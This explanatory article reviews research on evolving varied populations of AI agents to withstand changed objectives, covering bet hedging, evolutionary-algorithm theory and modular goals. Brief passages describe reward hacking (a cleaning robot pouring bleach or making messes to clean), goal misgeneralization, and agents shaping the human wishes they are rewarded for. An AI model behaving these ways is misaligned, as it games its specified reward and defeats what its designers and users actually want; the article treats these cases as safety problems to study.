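# Evolving populations of AI agents to withstand changed objectives

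## What it means for a population of agents to withstand a changed objective

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that observes its surroundings and chooses actions. Designers usually build an agent to achieve one goal, called its objective, and tune it until it does that well. But the objective can change, for example when a company revises its priorities or somebody notices that the original instructions were wrong. One proposed safeguard is to evolve a population of different agents, using a computer version of natural selection, so that some member already suits the new objective or can adapt to it quickly. The evidence for and against this comes from several fields, which use the same words, especially "robust", to mean different things.

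### Agents, rewards and fitness

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error from a numerical score. As Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, sets it out, the agent keeps an internal state, and its policy turns that state into an action. The environment sends back a new observation, the agent updates its state, and the cycle repeats. The policy is usually a neural network, so its behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, the parameters. Each action also earns a reward, and the agent's task is to find the policy π with the highest expected total:

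V(π) = E[R(s₀, a₀) + R(s₁, a₁) + … + R(sₜ, aₜ)]

Here s is the state at each step, a is the action the policy picks in that state, and R is the reward function. E is the average over all random outcomes. Most successful methods raise this total by gradient steps. They estimate which small change to the parameters would increase the reward, make that change, and repeat.

The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) uses the reward signal to define the agent's goal. That is convenient in a textbook, but here we need to distinguish the reward someone wrote down from the objective they wanted.

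Evolutionary methods also use a score, called fitness, which determines which members of the population the program copies. It usually covers a whole trial. In *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Neuroevolution*, Nisioti, Cossu and colleagues (2026) add up the rewards of an episode. Other researchers build the score by hand. For the simulated walking machines in *The Cost of Becoming* (2026), fitness is 1.00 × displacement − 0.28 × energy use − 0.83 × instability + 0.79 × recovery. Those weights are a judgement about what matters, and a different machine might score highest with other weights.

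### One generation of an evolutionary algorithm

In a toy example of the loop, with invented numbers, a programmer starts with four copies of the controller for an office-cleaning robot. The controller's policy has two parameters: how fast the robot drives and how close it comes to an obstacle before turning.

*Vary.* The program adds a little random noise to both parameters in each copy, which gives four slightly different robots.

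Each robot cleans the same office for ten minutes. Its fitness score is the floor area it cleans, in square metres, minus two points for every collision.

| Robot | Speed (m/s) | Turns at (cm) | Area cleaned | Collisions | Fitness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.3 | 40 | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| B | 0.5 | 15 | 16 | 3 | 10 |
| C | 0.4 | 30 | 14 | 1 | 12 |
| D | 0.6 | 10 | 19 | 8 | 3 |

*Select.* The program keeps the two best, C and B, and deletes A and D.

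*Copy.* It duplicates C and B to bring the population back to four, and the next round of variation starts from those.

Now suppose the company moves the robots into a room full of glass instruments and raises the penalty from two points per collision to six. Robot C would score 8, B −2 and D −29. The slow, cautious A would score highest, with 9, but the program has just deleted it. Much of the argument over evolved populations is about whether to keep agents like A, and what to give up to do so.

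Real runs are larger and often mix the two kinds of learning. In *Energy Costs and Neural Complexity Evolution in Changing Environments* (2025), each agent first trains by reinforcement learning for 1,000 episodes, and the program then averages its score over 100 unseen episodes. The top 10 per cent, 15 agents, become parents. Crossover, which mixes two parents' genes, and mutation produce their offspring, while the best two agents pass to the next generation unchanged. The cycle runs for 400 generations. Offspring inherit altered versions of the weights their parents had before training, so they do not inherit what their parents learned.

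Nisioti and colleagues compare two versions of the evolutionary loop. A genetic algorithm keeps an archive of N networks, makes new ones by adding noise to parents drawn from the archive, and keeps the fittest N of the old and new networks combined. Evolution strategies keep a single network θ, score many noisy copies of it, θ + σεᵢ, and then move θ towards the copies that scored well. The copies last one generation, and the run ends with one model. An argument that relies on having a varied population therefore applies to genetic algorithms but not to evolution strategies.

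### Three changes that are easy to confuse

The cleaning robot in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) is a common example in AI safety, the field that studies how to keep AI systems from doing harm. The robot can go wrong in at least three ways, which have different remedies.

**The environment changes but the goal stays the same.** Suppose the robot learned to clean on factory floors, where harsh cleaning materials worked well. In an office, the same materials could do a lot of damage. The office may also contain pets, which the robot has never seen and might try to wash with soap. Its owners still want a clean room with nothing harmed. Machine-learning researchers call it distribution shift when the situations an agent meets in use differ from those it trained on. Amodei and colleagues say a system in that position should often perform well anyway and should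 detect when it is performing badly.

**The designers replace the goal.** Suppose an office manager decides that quiet matters more than speed because people are now working late. A robot bred for speed no longer suits the job, even though the building is the same. Jeen (2025), in *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, uses a smart thermostat to distinguish a changed task from changed dynamics. An agent trained to hold a home at 22°C faces a new task if it is told to hold the home at 18°C, and new dynamics if it is moved to an office building that must also be held at 22°C. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) formalizes changing goals with a reward function that can vary over time within a family of reward functions, and the agent's own actions can influence how it changes. An agent may therefore come to suit people's new wishes partly because it helped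 shape them.

**The designers correct a goal they had specified badly.** Amodei and colleagues imagine a designer who notices that a robot's success at cleaning tracks the amount of bleach it uses, and so rewards it for using bleach. The robot may then pour bleach down the drain. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes how optimising a stand-in typically improves the true objective at first, until the correlation breaks and further optimisation makes things worse. A designer who then rewrites the reward still wants the same thing as before. *Inverse Reward Design* (2017) has the robot treat the written reward as evidence about what the designer meant in the situations she had in mind. If she never thought of lava, the robot can infer very little from the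 fact that the reward doesn't mention it.

Replacing a population's objective poses a different problem from correcting one that was wrong from the start. When an objective is replaced, the old scores accurately measured what was wanted at the time, and the population may still hold a useful range of skills. When an objective is corrected, selection has favoured agents that exploited the mistake in every earlier generation. For example, a population selected for bleach consumption may be very varied but contain only different ways of wasting bleach.

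A changed environment can be hard to distinguish from a changed objective. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes an agent trained to collect coins in a video game. In altered levels, it still got through the obstacles but no longer went for the coin. The change in environment revealed that the agent had been pursuing something else all along. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) stresses that this can happen even when the specification is correct, so the designers have no faulty reward to repair.

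Most experiments make only the first of these changes. *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities* (2022), a survey, lists four things that can differ between training and testing: the starting state, the dynamics, the reward and the observations. It found that most papers vary the dynamics. Nisioti and colleagues, whose comparison of evolution with reinforcement learning is among the broadest, offset the observations, altered the physics or the level, or reversed the actions, but never changed what counted as success. Such results apply to a replaced goal only by analogy. The analogy is better when the change forces an agent to unlearn a habit, as reversing a robot's controls does and a new goal would.

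### Four things called robust

The same experiments are useful for a different reason: they measure separately several properties that researchers tend to lump together.

One kind of robustness is mutational robustness, which is how well a single agent tolerates changes to its parameters. Nisioti and colleagues measure it by pushing a trained network's weights in random directions and finding the distance at which half of the altered networks no longer solve the task, which they call the neighbourhood width. A cleaning robot with a wide neighbourhood keeps cleaning after small random changes to its controller, but it may not be able to handle a new surface such as carpet.

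The carpet tests how sturdy the agent's behaviour is when its parameters stay fixed and its circumstances change. *The Effect of Training Schedules on Morphological Robustness and Generalization* (2024) defines robustness in this sense, as sufficient performance under small perturbations relative to the training data. Nisioti and colleagues' corresponding measure is zero-shot transfer, the score on the next task before any training on it.

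An agent can fail under a changed objective and still have descendants that soon succeed. Biologists call this capacity of a lineage evolvability. Evolvability conflicts less with mutational robustness when measured across a population than in a single genome, where mutations with little effect give selection little to work with. *Sloppiness, robustness, and evolvability in systems biology* (2008) computed evolvability for both individual parameter sets and populations sharing the same behaviour, and found it significantly higher for the populations.

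The last sense is coverage, which means that the population contains a member suited to each objective that might come up, even if no single member is robust. Nisioti and colleagues showed this in DeepSea, a test with a single rewarded path, where every switch changes which actions lead along it. When they rewarded members for behaving differently from one another, the best member found the path again after 57 per cent of switches, against 11 per cent under the plain genetic algorithm. Averaging the members' weights into one network removed the advantage, because the members solved different tasks and their average solved none. Coverage therefore helps only if someone can pick out the right member after the change, which requires a trustworthy score for the new objective.

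Coverage can also be lost and regained. In *Habitats* (2026), a population evolves its own objectives, built from properties of numbers such as parity and divisibility. In one run, a generalist displaced the specialists and the range of objectives shrank, but later generations restored it. Anyone who needed a specialist during the contraction would not have found one. In another run, the population kept a broad mixture throughout.

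In practice, the method that does best on one of these properties may not do best on another. Evolution strategies had the widest neighbourhoods of the methods Nisioti and colleagues tried. The genetic algorithm learned new tasks best in ten of their eighteen settings, but it forgot more than evolution strategies in every one. A claim that evolution makes agents "robust" therefore means little unless the reader knows which property its author measured.

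### How the idea entered AI safety

The link between evolutionary computation and AI safety owes much to Lehman (2019), in *Evolutionary Computation and AI Safety*. Joel Lehman, then at Uber AI, took over the cleaning robot of Amodei and colleagues and supposed that evolution had produced its controller. He then went through their five problems in turn:

- negative side effects, as when the robot breaks a vase on its way to the mess;
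- reward hacking, as when it makes new messes in order to clean them up;
- scalable oversight, the difficulty of combining cheap scores with rare and expensive human inspection;
- safe exploration, which is awkward for evolution because a mutated copy of a safe controller may be unsafe;
- distributional shift, which Lehman also calls drift.

To handle drift, Lehman points to ongoing work in evolutionary computation. Evolution can continue as circumstances change, which may also favour representations that yield useful variants. Evolved agents can learn how to learn, so that they correct their mistakes quickly. He also proposes a benchmark in which a program generates environments and slowly changes their character over evolutionary time, while researchers count catastrophic failures. He takes from *Inverse Reward Design* the idea that an agent should trust its fitness function only in the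 kinds of situation the function was written for. In other situations, the agent might ask a human or hand control to a policy known to be safe.

The first suggestion has some support. Milano, Carvalho and Nolfi (2017), in *Moderate Environmental Variation Promotes the Evolution of Robust Solutions*, found that agents evolved in environments that varied across generations outperformed those evolved in environments that did not, regardless of how much variation the agents met while being scored. Performance also rose when the variation during scoring and the rate of change across generations were both moderate. But continued evolution needs fresh trials, and in an office those trials happen around people. It also selects for whatever the score rewards, so it doesn't protect against a score that was wrong from the start.

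Lehman writes that experiments in evolutionary robotics do not always check how a behaviour generalises, and that "the training set doubles as the testing set". A robot that scores well under those conditions may have memorised its environment. Some later work tests more carefully. *The Cost of Becoming* trains its machines in three fixed environments and holds back others for testing. *Behavioral Persistence and Incomplete Functional Transfer of Co-evolved Communication in Evolutionary Robotics* (2026) moves controllers evolved in a flat, two-dimensional world into a three-dimensional one with realistic physics, without retraining. Both change the environment but not the goal.

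Lehman sees evolution's capacity for variety as a special strength, but he mostly suggests using it to evolve diverse test situations that expose hidden flaws in a policy. Quality diversity algorithms, which keep the best candidate of each of many kinds, are one way to do this. Keeping a diverse population of agents in case the objective changes is a further step that needs its own argument.

Researchers disagree about whether to evolve populations of agents for this purpose. Some would keep a variety of agents in reserve, expecting that one of them will suit the next objective. Others argue that agents evolved under changing objectives become quick to adapt to new ones. A third group thinks that one agent is enough if it is trained on a broad enough range of tasks. Supporters of ensembles also want several models, but would train them separately and compare their outputs instead of evolving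 them. Some safety researchers consider selection among AI agents dangerous in itself, because it favours whatever gets copied, whether or not anybody wanted it.

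## The case for keeping varied agents in reserve

The argument for keeping varied agents in reserve draws on an idea biologists call bet hedging. In 1966 the biologist Dan Cohen studied desert annuals, whose seeds do not all sprout in the same year. If they did, one drought could kill all of a plant's offspring. A plant that keeps some of its seeds dormant has slightly fewer seedlings in a good year but still has seeds left after a bad one.

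The same reasoning applies to AI agents. If a company changes its objective, the change affects every copy at once, and a uniform population fails all together. A mixed population performs somewhat worse before the change, but some of its agents still work afterward, and the designers can build on those. They don't have to predict the new objective, as long as the population contains an agent that suits it.

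### The arithmetic of bet hedging

*Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) uses a model that Thomas Brennan and Andrew Lo published in 2011. A lineage is a large group of agents that inherit the same behaviour. Each agent takes action a with probability f and otherwise takes action b. The environment is then in one of two states, the same for every agent. In state α, which has probability p, an agent that chose a leaves m copies of itself and an agent that chose b leaves none. In state β, only the agents that chose b leave copies. For cleaning robots, a might mean cleaning fast and b cleaning quietly, with managers who want speed in some generations and quiet in others.

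Because the lineage is large, a share f of it picks action a. Its size therefore multiplies by mf in state α and by m(1−f) in state β. Sizes multiply from one generation to the next, so long-run growth depends on the average logarithm of these factors:

I(f) = p log(mf) + (1−p) log(m(1−f)) = log m + p log f + (1−p) log(1−f)

The best f is where the slope, p/f − (1−p)/(1−f), equals zero. That happens only at f = p, and the curve bends downwards on both sides, so this is the maximum. The lineage grows fastest when the share of agents taking each action equals the probability that the action succeeds. Any other f costs it

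I(p) − I(f) = p log(p/f) + (1−p) log((1−p)/(1−f))

in growth per generation. This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. Lo and Zhao call the loss growth regret.

Suppose p = 0.6 and m = 2.2. A lineage with f = 0.6 grows by about 12 per cent per generation (a log growth rate of 0.115). A lineage with f = 0.9 is weighted more heavily towards the likelier state and shrinks by about 18 per cent per generation (a log growth rate of −0.196). Over 20 generations with the typical mix of 12 α and 8 β, the first lineage grows about tenfold and the second shrinks to about 2 per cent of its original size.

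The shrinking lineage has the larger expected size. Its average growth factor is 2.2 × (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1) = 1.28, against 1.14 for the lineage that matches the odds. A few very lucky histories with hardly any β pull that average up. The lineage dwindles in nearly all the others.

Designers will rarely know p, but small errors in estimating it slow growth only slightly, because near the best f the loss rises with the square of the error. A lineage that splits itself in half still grows by 0.095 per generation, but one with f = 1 dies out the first time β comes up. Hedging also isn't enough if agents reproduce too slowly. With p = 0.6, even the best-hedged lineage shrinks if m is below about 1.96.

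John Kelly, an engineer at Bell Labs, had reached the same rule in 1956 for a gambler who bets all their money on each race. The gambler's money, which corresponds to the copies in the evolutionary version, grows fastest if it is divided among the horses in proportion to their chances of winning.

### What has to vary, and what has to be shared

Hedging helps a lineage grow in this model because every agent faces the same state. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) gives an example in which the environment rewards one action in 80 per cent of generations. An agent that matches those odds, taking the likelier action 80 per cent of the time, earns a reward only 68 per cent of the time. An agent that always takes the likelier action earns one 80 per cent of the time, but its lineage grows more slowly. If each agent faced its own independent state, failures would average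 out within a generation, and the lineage should always take the likelier action. If all agents share the same state half the time, the lineage grows fastest by taking the likelier action 88 per cent of the time.

Copies of an AI model are closer to the first case. In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, Lo and Zhao (2026) point out that copies which share weights and infrastructure can all fail together. A company-wide change of objective is also a shared event. But Lo and Zhao add that mixing helps only if the copies choose independently, because a thousand copies acting on the same coin toss all make the same choice, which leaves the lineage with a single bet.

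How the variety passes to the next generation also matters. Suppose a group has 60 agents that always clean fast and 40 that always clean quietly, and each leaves only copies of its own kind. When the managers want speed, this group grows as much as 100 agents that each choose speed with probability 0.6, because growth in one generation depends only on the group's average behaviour. But selection removes every quiet specialist, so the group dies out when the managers next want quiet. Cohen's plants avoid this because each plant makes both kinds of seed. A reserve of specialists lacks this protection, so it needs a rule that preserves agents whose specialty is not currently wanted.

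### The price of leaving it to selection

So far p has stayed fixed while the states varied, but a replaced objective is more like a lasting change in p. Lo and Zhao calculate how long a population takes to recover from such a change. In their example, p changes permanently from 0.4 to 0.6. One agent in 10,000 already has f = 0.6, the best value after the change, and the rest have f = 0.4.

Selection alone is slow here. The ratio of adapted to unadapted agents rises by half in state α (0.6/0.4 = 1.5) and falls by a third in state β. Because α occurs 60 per cent of the time, the natural log of the ratio grows by an average of only 0.081 per generation. The adapted agents therefore need roughly 114 generations to reach half the population, and for most of that time the population behaves almost as it did before.

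Every tenfold drop in the adapted agents' starting share adds about 28 generations to the time the population takes to adapt, a delay that Lo and Zhao call the seed penalty. If the share is zero, the population never adapts, because their model has no mutation to create the missing behaviour. A real evolutionary algorithm does have mutation, but the right mutant would first have to appear, and its descendants would then have to spread.

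Lo and Zhao compare this with two faster processes. With inherited learning, each generation of the unadapted lineage closes a tenth of the gap between its behaviour and the new best behaviour, and passes the improvement on. With directed search, an agent first makes an altered version of itself that closes a random fraction of the gap, up to half, and then learns as in the first process. The table gives the average number of generations, over 200,000 simulated histories, until growth regret falls to a given fraction of its starting level.

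| Regret remaining | Selection alone | Inherited learning | Directed search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 125 | 11 | 3.4 |
| 1% | 145 | 22 | 6.2 |
| 0.1% | 160 | 33 | 9.0 |

An agent that tries ten variants per generation and keeps the best reaches 1 per cent in 3.9 generations instead of 6.2. Lo and Zhao prove that each extra variant always helps, but by less than the one before. They also prove that with learning, the expected time stays bounded no matter how rare the adapted agents are, even if there are none.

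If agents learn well, a small reserve adds very little, which is a problem for the insurance argument. In this example, the ranking in the table holds in the long run only if learning closes more than 7.8 per cent of the gap in each generation. Below that, selection alone has the faster long-run rate, because slow learning makes the two lineages more alike and leaves less variation for selection to act on.

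The model's assumptions also favour learning and search, since both always move towards the right behaviour and an outside evaluator always recognises the best variant. A wrong evaluator would lead the agents to the wrong behaviour just as quickly. So a reserve is most useful when nobody knows which way the agents should change, or when they change slowly.

Designers also don't have to wait the 145 generations that adapted agents would need to spread through a small reproductive advantage alone. If designers could identify the adapted agents and double their share each generation, agents that started as one in 10,000 would fill the population in about 14 generations. Designers could also copy an adapted agent 10,000 times in one step.

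### Keeping up with a moving target

Theorists of evolutionary algorithms have studied changing objectives in larger search spaces. In *Populations can be essential in tracking dynamic optima*, Dang, Jansen and Lehre (2016) asked whether a population helps when the objective changes, which was often claimed but had been proved only in special cases. Their candidates are strings of n bits, and each trial of a candidate takes one time step. An algorithm *tracks* the optimum if, throughout an exponentially long run, a fixed fraction of the candidates in every stretch of moderate length are optimal when it tries them, with a chance of failure that shrinks exponentially as n grows.

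In their main example, a candidate scores 1 if it differs from a hidden target string in at most r places and 0 otherwise. From time to time, a few bits of the target change.

The simplest algorithm keeps a single candidate. At each step it copies the candidate, flips each bit of the copy with probability 1/n, and keeps the copy instead if it scores at least as well. Every candidate inside the optimal region scores 1, so selection does not favour those closer to the target. Most of the current candidate's bits are already correct, so most flips take it further from the target, and it spends a good part of its time at the edge of the region. When the target jumps, a candidate at the edge has a constant chance of ending up outside the region.

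Outside the optimal region, every candidate scores 0, so the algorithm accepts any change. Far more strings lie far from the target than near it, so the candidate drifts away and is very unlikely to return. Dang and colleagues prove that, if r is less than about 15 per cent of the string's length, the single candidate spends only an exponentially small share of its time in the optimal region.

A population can survive the same jumps. The algorithm makes each new member by picking a parent, favoring those with high scores, and mutating it. Suppose a tenth of the members are in the optimal region, and a mutated copy of one of them has a chance ρ of landing in the region, wherever the region is by then. If selection picks those members more than 1/ρ times as often as uniform random choice would, it makes up for the mutations that miss, and each new member has a better than one-in-ten chance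 of being in the region.

The number that succeed behaves like the number of heads in a series of coin tosses, which is less likely to fall far below average with more tosses. The chance that a generation drops below a tenth therefore shrinks exponentially as the population grows. Doubling the population roughly squares a small risk, so one in a thousand becomes one in a million.

But the population can't grow without limit, because trying each member takes time. If it has 1,000 members and the target jumps every 500 steps, the target will move about twice while the algorithm still relies on old scores. In their example, Dang and colleagues keep the population below half the average number of steps between jumps.

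The theorem also assumes that each change is small enough for mutation to bridge. One way to select a parent is to draw k members at random and take the best. If r is a tenth of the string's length, the proof requires a k of just over 30 when the target jumps by one bit, 1,200 when it jumps by two and 81,000 when it jumps by three. The proof shows only that these values are enough, so a real run might manage with less, but the guarantee weakens quickly as the jumps get larger. A manager who replaces speed with quiet as the objective may move the target much further than any mutation can reach.

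The objective changes in this theorem, unlike in most experiments with agents. But the population starts inside the optimal region and uses no special rule to stay varied. It succeeds because it has many similar members in or near that region, and some of them end up well placed after each change. The theorem therefore supports keeping a large population, but it provides little evidence on whether to keep very different agents for a very different objective.

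Some changing objectives can be met without a population. *The (1+1)-EA in Dynamic Environments* (Hasebe, Lengler and Ravi, 2026) studies scores in which the weights on the bits change at every step but stay positive, so the best string is always all ones. A single evolving candidate finds that string quickly if the mutation rate is below a limit. For a string of n bits, the limit is about 1.59/n when the weights are a shuffled list of powers of two, and about 2.77/n when they are random numbers between 0 and 1.

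When the mutation rate is above the limit, the algorithm flips several bits at once too often. It accepts copies that gain one heavily weighted bit and lose several others, so it needs exponential time. With powers of two as weights and a mutation rate of 3/n, it stalls with about 73 per cent of the bits correct. If designers only reorder priorities among things they always wanted, one agent good at all of them may be enough. Hasebe and colleagues describe the effect of populations in earlier work as "two-sided", because a larger population can make higher mutation rates safe in one setting and cause an exponential slowdown in another.

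### Which kind of variety helps

Programmers can use many different rules to force a population to stay varied. *The Benefits of Population Diversity in Evolutionary Algorithms* (Sudholt, 2018) reviews what mathematicians have proved about these rules. One of the few results for changing objectives comes from Pietro Oliveto and Christine Zarges's analysis of a test function named BALANCE.

Each candidate for BALANCE is a string in two halves. Filling the first half with ones, from left to right, leads to the optimum. The second half offers a smaller, easier reward that alternates between favoring ones and favoring zeros. A candidate with too many of either in its second half lands in a trap, cut off from the optimum by a band of strings that score nothing. When the reward changes slowly, an ordinary population has time to move all the way into a trap.

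Banning exact duplicates doesn't help, because the members still differ by only a few bits and enter the trap together. *Deterministic crowding*, in which each new candidate competes only with its own parent, also fails. It keeps the lines of descent separate, but each still tends to run into a trap.

A rule that allows only one member for each score works if the population size is close to n or larger. The population gradually fills the trap with one member per score. After that, a newcomer in the trap can replace only a member with the same score, which leaves room for a lineage heading for the optimum.

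The ranking reverses on TwoMax, a fixed function with two equally high peaks, one at all ones and one at all zeros. Crowding with ten members finishes with members on both peaks at least 99.8 per cent of the time. The rule of one member per score fails because members with the same score on opposite slopes compete for one place. Sudholt concludes that a mechanism that works on one problem may not work on another. A designer therefore needs some idea of how the population will go wrong before choosing how to keep it varied.

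The result closest to a true reserve concerns a function named MAZE, whose optimum moves one step at a time along a path. In each phase, the old and new positions alternate as the best. An algorithm that keeps a single candidate may end the phase on the old position, and it then loses the path at the next step. Andrei Lissovoi and Carsten Witt proved that a modest number of separate single-candidate searches, called islands, can follow the path to its end. At least one island is very likely to be in the right place when the next phase begins, and the others copy it. If the islands copy one another at other times, they may all lose the path.

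These functions are artificial, built to expose particular weaknesses, but broader tests provide some support. In *On the Use of Diversity Mechanisms in Dynamic Constrained Continuous Optimization*, Hasani-Shoreh and Neumann (2019) added the most common diversity mechanisms to a standard evolutionary algorithm and ran it on problems that change over time. The mechanisms significantly improved its results in most test cases.

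### When a designer's losses compound

Log growth suits a lineage because a lineage can only grow from what has survived, but designers often don't face that constraint. Suppose a firm rents 100 robots every day, whatever happened the day before, and earns a pound for each one that suits that day's demand. Customers want fast robots on 60 per cent of days and quiet ones on the rest. If all the robots are fast, the firm earns an average of £60 a day. With 60 fast robots and 40 quiet ones, it earns £60 on some days and £40 on others, an average of £52. The only benefit of hedging here is a steadier income, which is 13 per cent lower on average.

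Now suppose the firm has to pay for each day's robots out of the previous day's earnings. The all-fast fleet earns nothing on the first quiet day, so the firm closes. Kelly drew the same distinction for gamblers. Someone who can bet a dollar a week, without reinvesting the winnings, should put the whole dollar on the bet with the highest expected return.

A designer's losses compound when a failure leaves less to work with later. In Lo and Zhao's model of coexistence, for example, the revenue from one generation of AI systems pays for the next. Brennan and colleagues consider deployments that a single violation can end. Losses add up without compounding when the designers can retrain a failed agent overnight, or when each customer judges only the copy they use.

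The case for hedging also depends on how badly the wrong action fails. In the simple model, an agent that takes the wrong action leaves no copies. Lo and Zhao's coexistence paper gives a more general formula, from Brennan and Lo's original work, that allows for partial success. With p = 0.6, if the wrong action leaves half as many copies as the right one, the best share for the likelier action rises from 0.6 to 0.8. If it leaves two-thirds as many, the best share is 1 and hedging no longer helps, even though losses still compound. The argument is therefore strongest for changes that would make the current agents useless, and weak for changes that would make them mediocre.

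Designers can also store a working agent and copy it later, which Cohen's plants could not do. They don't need to keep 40 per cent of their robots quiet in case the objective changes to require quiet. One stored copy may be enough if they can recognise that it suits the new objective and put it to work before the old agents do much damage. This is a good reason to keep old and unusual agents, but it is a stronger argument for an archive than for a population that keeps evolving.

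Finally, the model leaves out any damage that failing agents do before they disappear, such as breaking glass. The only penalty for a wrong action is that the agent leaves no copies. In a population split 60–40, two-fifths of the agents do the wrong thing whenever α comes up, and three-fifths do whenever β does. If a single bad act can cause serious harm, spreading the agents over more behaviours may make that harm more likely. Brennan and colleagues' version does rule out the clearest cases. The best share for an action that people never reward is zero, so hedging can justify keeping some quiet robots among the fast ones but not keeping a robot that pours bleach down the drain.

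## The case for evolving agents under changing goals

An archive of old agents helps only if one of them suits the new objective. Designers can also breed agents whose descendants adapt quickly, by repeatedly changing the goal as the agents evolve. This should favour lineages in which a small mutation makes a large and useful difference to behaviour.

The biologists Marc Kirschner and John Gerhart describe something similar in living things, which they call facilitated variation. In their account, the way an organism develops makes random mutations more likely to produce useful results. For example, a change in the amount of growth hormone in an embryo's limb bud can reshape the whole limb. The bones, muscles, blood vessels and nerves all grow to fit, without a separate mutation for each.

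It is harder to explain how such an arrangement could evolve, because natural selection can't favour a trait for a benefit that hasn't arrived, and readiness for a future goal seems to be that kind of trait.

### Goals built from shared parts

In 2005, Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon proposed an explanation they called modularly varying goals, in which the goal changes from time to time but every version combines the same subgoals. In *Facilitated Variation* (2008), Parter, Kashtan and Alon tested whether lineages that evolved under such goals also adapt faster to goals they have never encountered.

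The main test used simulated electronic circuits. Each circuit has four inputs (x, y, w and z), which can be 0 or 1, and one output. It is made entirely of NAND gates, which output 0 only when both inputs are 1. Its genome is a string of bits that determines how the gates connect. Fitness is the fraction of the 16 possible input combinations for which the circuit gives the right output.

One of the goals was

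G₁ = (x XOR y) OR (w XOR z)

XOR gives 1 when its two inputs differ, so G₁ asks whether either pair is mismatched. Another goal replaced one XOR with EQ, which gives 1 when the inputs match:

G₂ = (x EQ y) OR (w XOR z)

G₁ and G₂ differ in only one subgoal, but a circuit that was perfect for G₁ gets half its answers wrong under G₂. In the eight cases where w and z differ, both goals require a 1. In the other eight, the answer depends only on x and y, and the two goals require opposite answers.

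Some populations evolved towards a single goal, G₁, throughout. For others, the goal switched every 20 generations in runs of 100,000 generations. After a few thousand generations, the populations with changing goals adapted to each switch with only one or two mutations, often within a single generation. When the goal switched for populations that had evolved only towards G₁, they needed about a dozen times as many generations and five times as many mutations to adapt.

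A circuit built by hand shows how one mutation can correct half the answers. One group of gates computes x XOR y, and another gate inverts the result to give x EQ y. A second group does the same for w and z. The final NAND gate receives both EQ results, so it outputs 0 only when both pairs match, as G₁ requires. If a mutation moves one of the final gate's input wires from x EQ y to x XOR y, the circuit outputs 0 only when x and y differ while w and z match, as G₂ requires.

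Parter and colleagues found switches of this kind in the evolved genomes and named them genetic triggers. They identified them by measuring how much information the content of each genome position gave about the current goal. In one circuit, the two positions that stood out were 31, where a change helped the circuit adapt to G₂, and 28, where a change helped it adapt to a goal with EQ on the other pair of inputs. In these lineages, the typical effect of a mutation on modules other than its own was also only a quarter of that in fixed-goal circuits.

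The same thing happened with RNA, a molecule that folds into a shape determined by its sequence. The goals were the clover-leaf shape of a natural RNA molecule and variants in which an open loop replaced one of the hairpin-shaped arms. After evolution under changing goals, a single mutation in a hairpin's stem could open or close the hairpin.

### Why switching helps

Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues (2009), in *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure*, reduced the idea to a model that they could solve exactly. In its smallest version, the agent is a two-by-two table of numbers, A, that turns an input v into an output Av. If the goal is the output u, its fitness is

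F(A) = F₀ − ε‖A‖² − ‖Av − u‖²

F₀ is the highest possible benefit, and ε is small. ‖A‖² is the sum of the squares of the four numbers in the table and represents the penalty for maintaining connections. The last term is the squared distance between the agent's output and the correct one.

Suppose the only goal is to turn the input (1, 1) into the output (1, 1). The best agent sets all four of its connections to ½. It averages its inputs, which happens to give the right answer, and its connection penalty is ε. A modular agent, which passes each input straight to its own output, also gives the right answer, but its penalty is 2ε. Selection therefore favours the averaging agent.

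If the goal alternates with a second one, to turn (1, −1) into (1, −1), the averaging agent fails because it outputs (0, 0). Only the modular agent satisfies both goals, and evolution converges on it even though the two goals never apply at the same time.

Alternating goals also speeds up evolution. With one goal, the agent soon reaches a range of tables that all give the right answer. It then moves slowly along that range, guided only by the small connection cost, which takes time proportional to 1/ε. When two goals alternate quickly, each pulls the agent strongly in the direction where the other barely pulls at all. In the model, this makes the slowest part of the process about 100 times faster for ε = 0.01. In the earlier circuit simulations, switching sped up evolution more for harder goals. The speed-up grew roughly as the 0.7 power of the time needed under a fixed goal, so a goal that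 took 100 times longer had a speed-up about 25 times larger.

The modular agent's history can help or hurt it, depending on the new goal. Suppose both agents receive (3, 5), an input new to both. If the new goal is to pass on the numbers unchanged, the modular agent already does so, while the averaging agent outputs (4, 4). But if the new goal is to swap the numbers and output (5, 3), the modular agent's squared error is 8 and the averaging agent's is only 2.

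### How similar a new goal has to be

Parter and colleagues' circuits had the same limitation. In contests on new goals, half the starting population came from lineages evolved under changing goals and half from those evolved under a fixed goal. The table shows the share of contests in which descendants of the changing-goal lineages took over.

| New goal | Circuits | RNA |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar subgoals in a new combination | about 75% | about 68% |
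| One unfamiliar subgoal | about 70% | no significant difference in speed of adaptation |
| Chosen at random | about 50% | not reported |

On randomly chosen goals, the lineages with changing goals adapted as slowly as the fixed-goal lineages, or even more slowly.

Kouvaris, Clune and colleagues (2017), in *How evolution learns to generalise*, explain this by comparing evolution with machine learning. A model can handle new examples only if it has learned regularities that they share with its training examples. If it memorises the details of its training examples instead, it does worse on new ones, which is called overfitting. A lineage can likewise become very good at returning to its past goals and poor at reaching others.

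Kouvaris and colleagues simulated a network of genes that grew into an insect-like creature with four possible features, such as wings or a tail, each either present or absent. Eight combinations counted as useful, but selection favored only three of them, one at a time. The researchers then started the network from 5,000 random states to see which creatures it tended to produce.

At a moderate rate of switching, the network produced the three creatures it had evolved towards and, rarely, three new combinations. Early in the run, it became better suited to both past and future environments. Later, it kept improving on the past ones but got worse on the rest, as an overfitted model does. No rate of switching produced all eight combinations.

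A small fitness penalty for each connection let the network combine features from past goals freely. With fewer connections, the network kept only the links within each feature and couldn't encode accidental links between features, such as those between two features that had appeared together in all three past goals. But when the penalty was too strong, the network retained nothing useful about its past.

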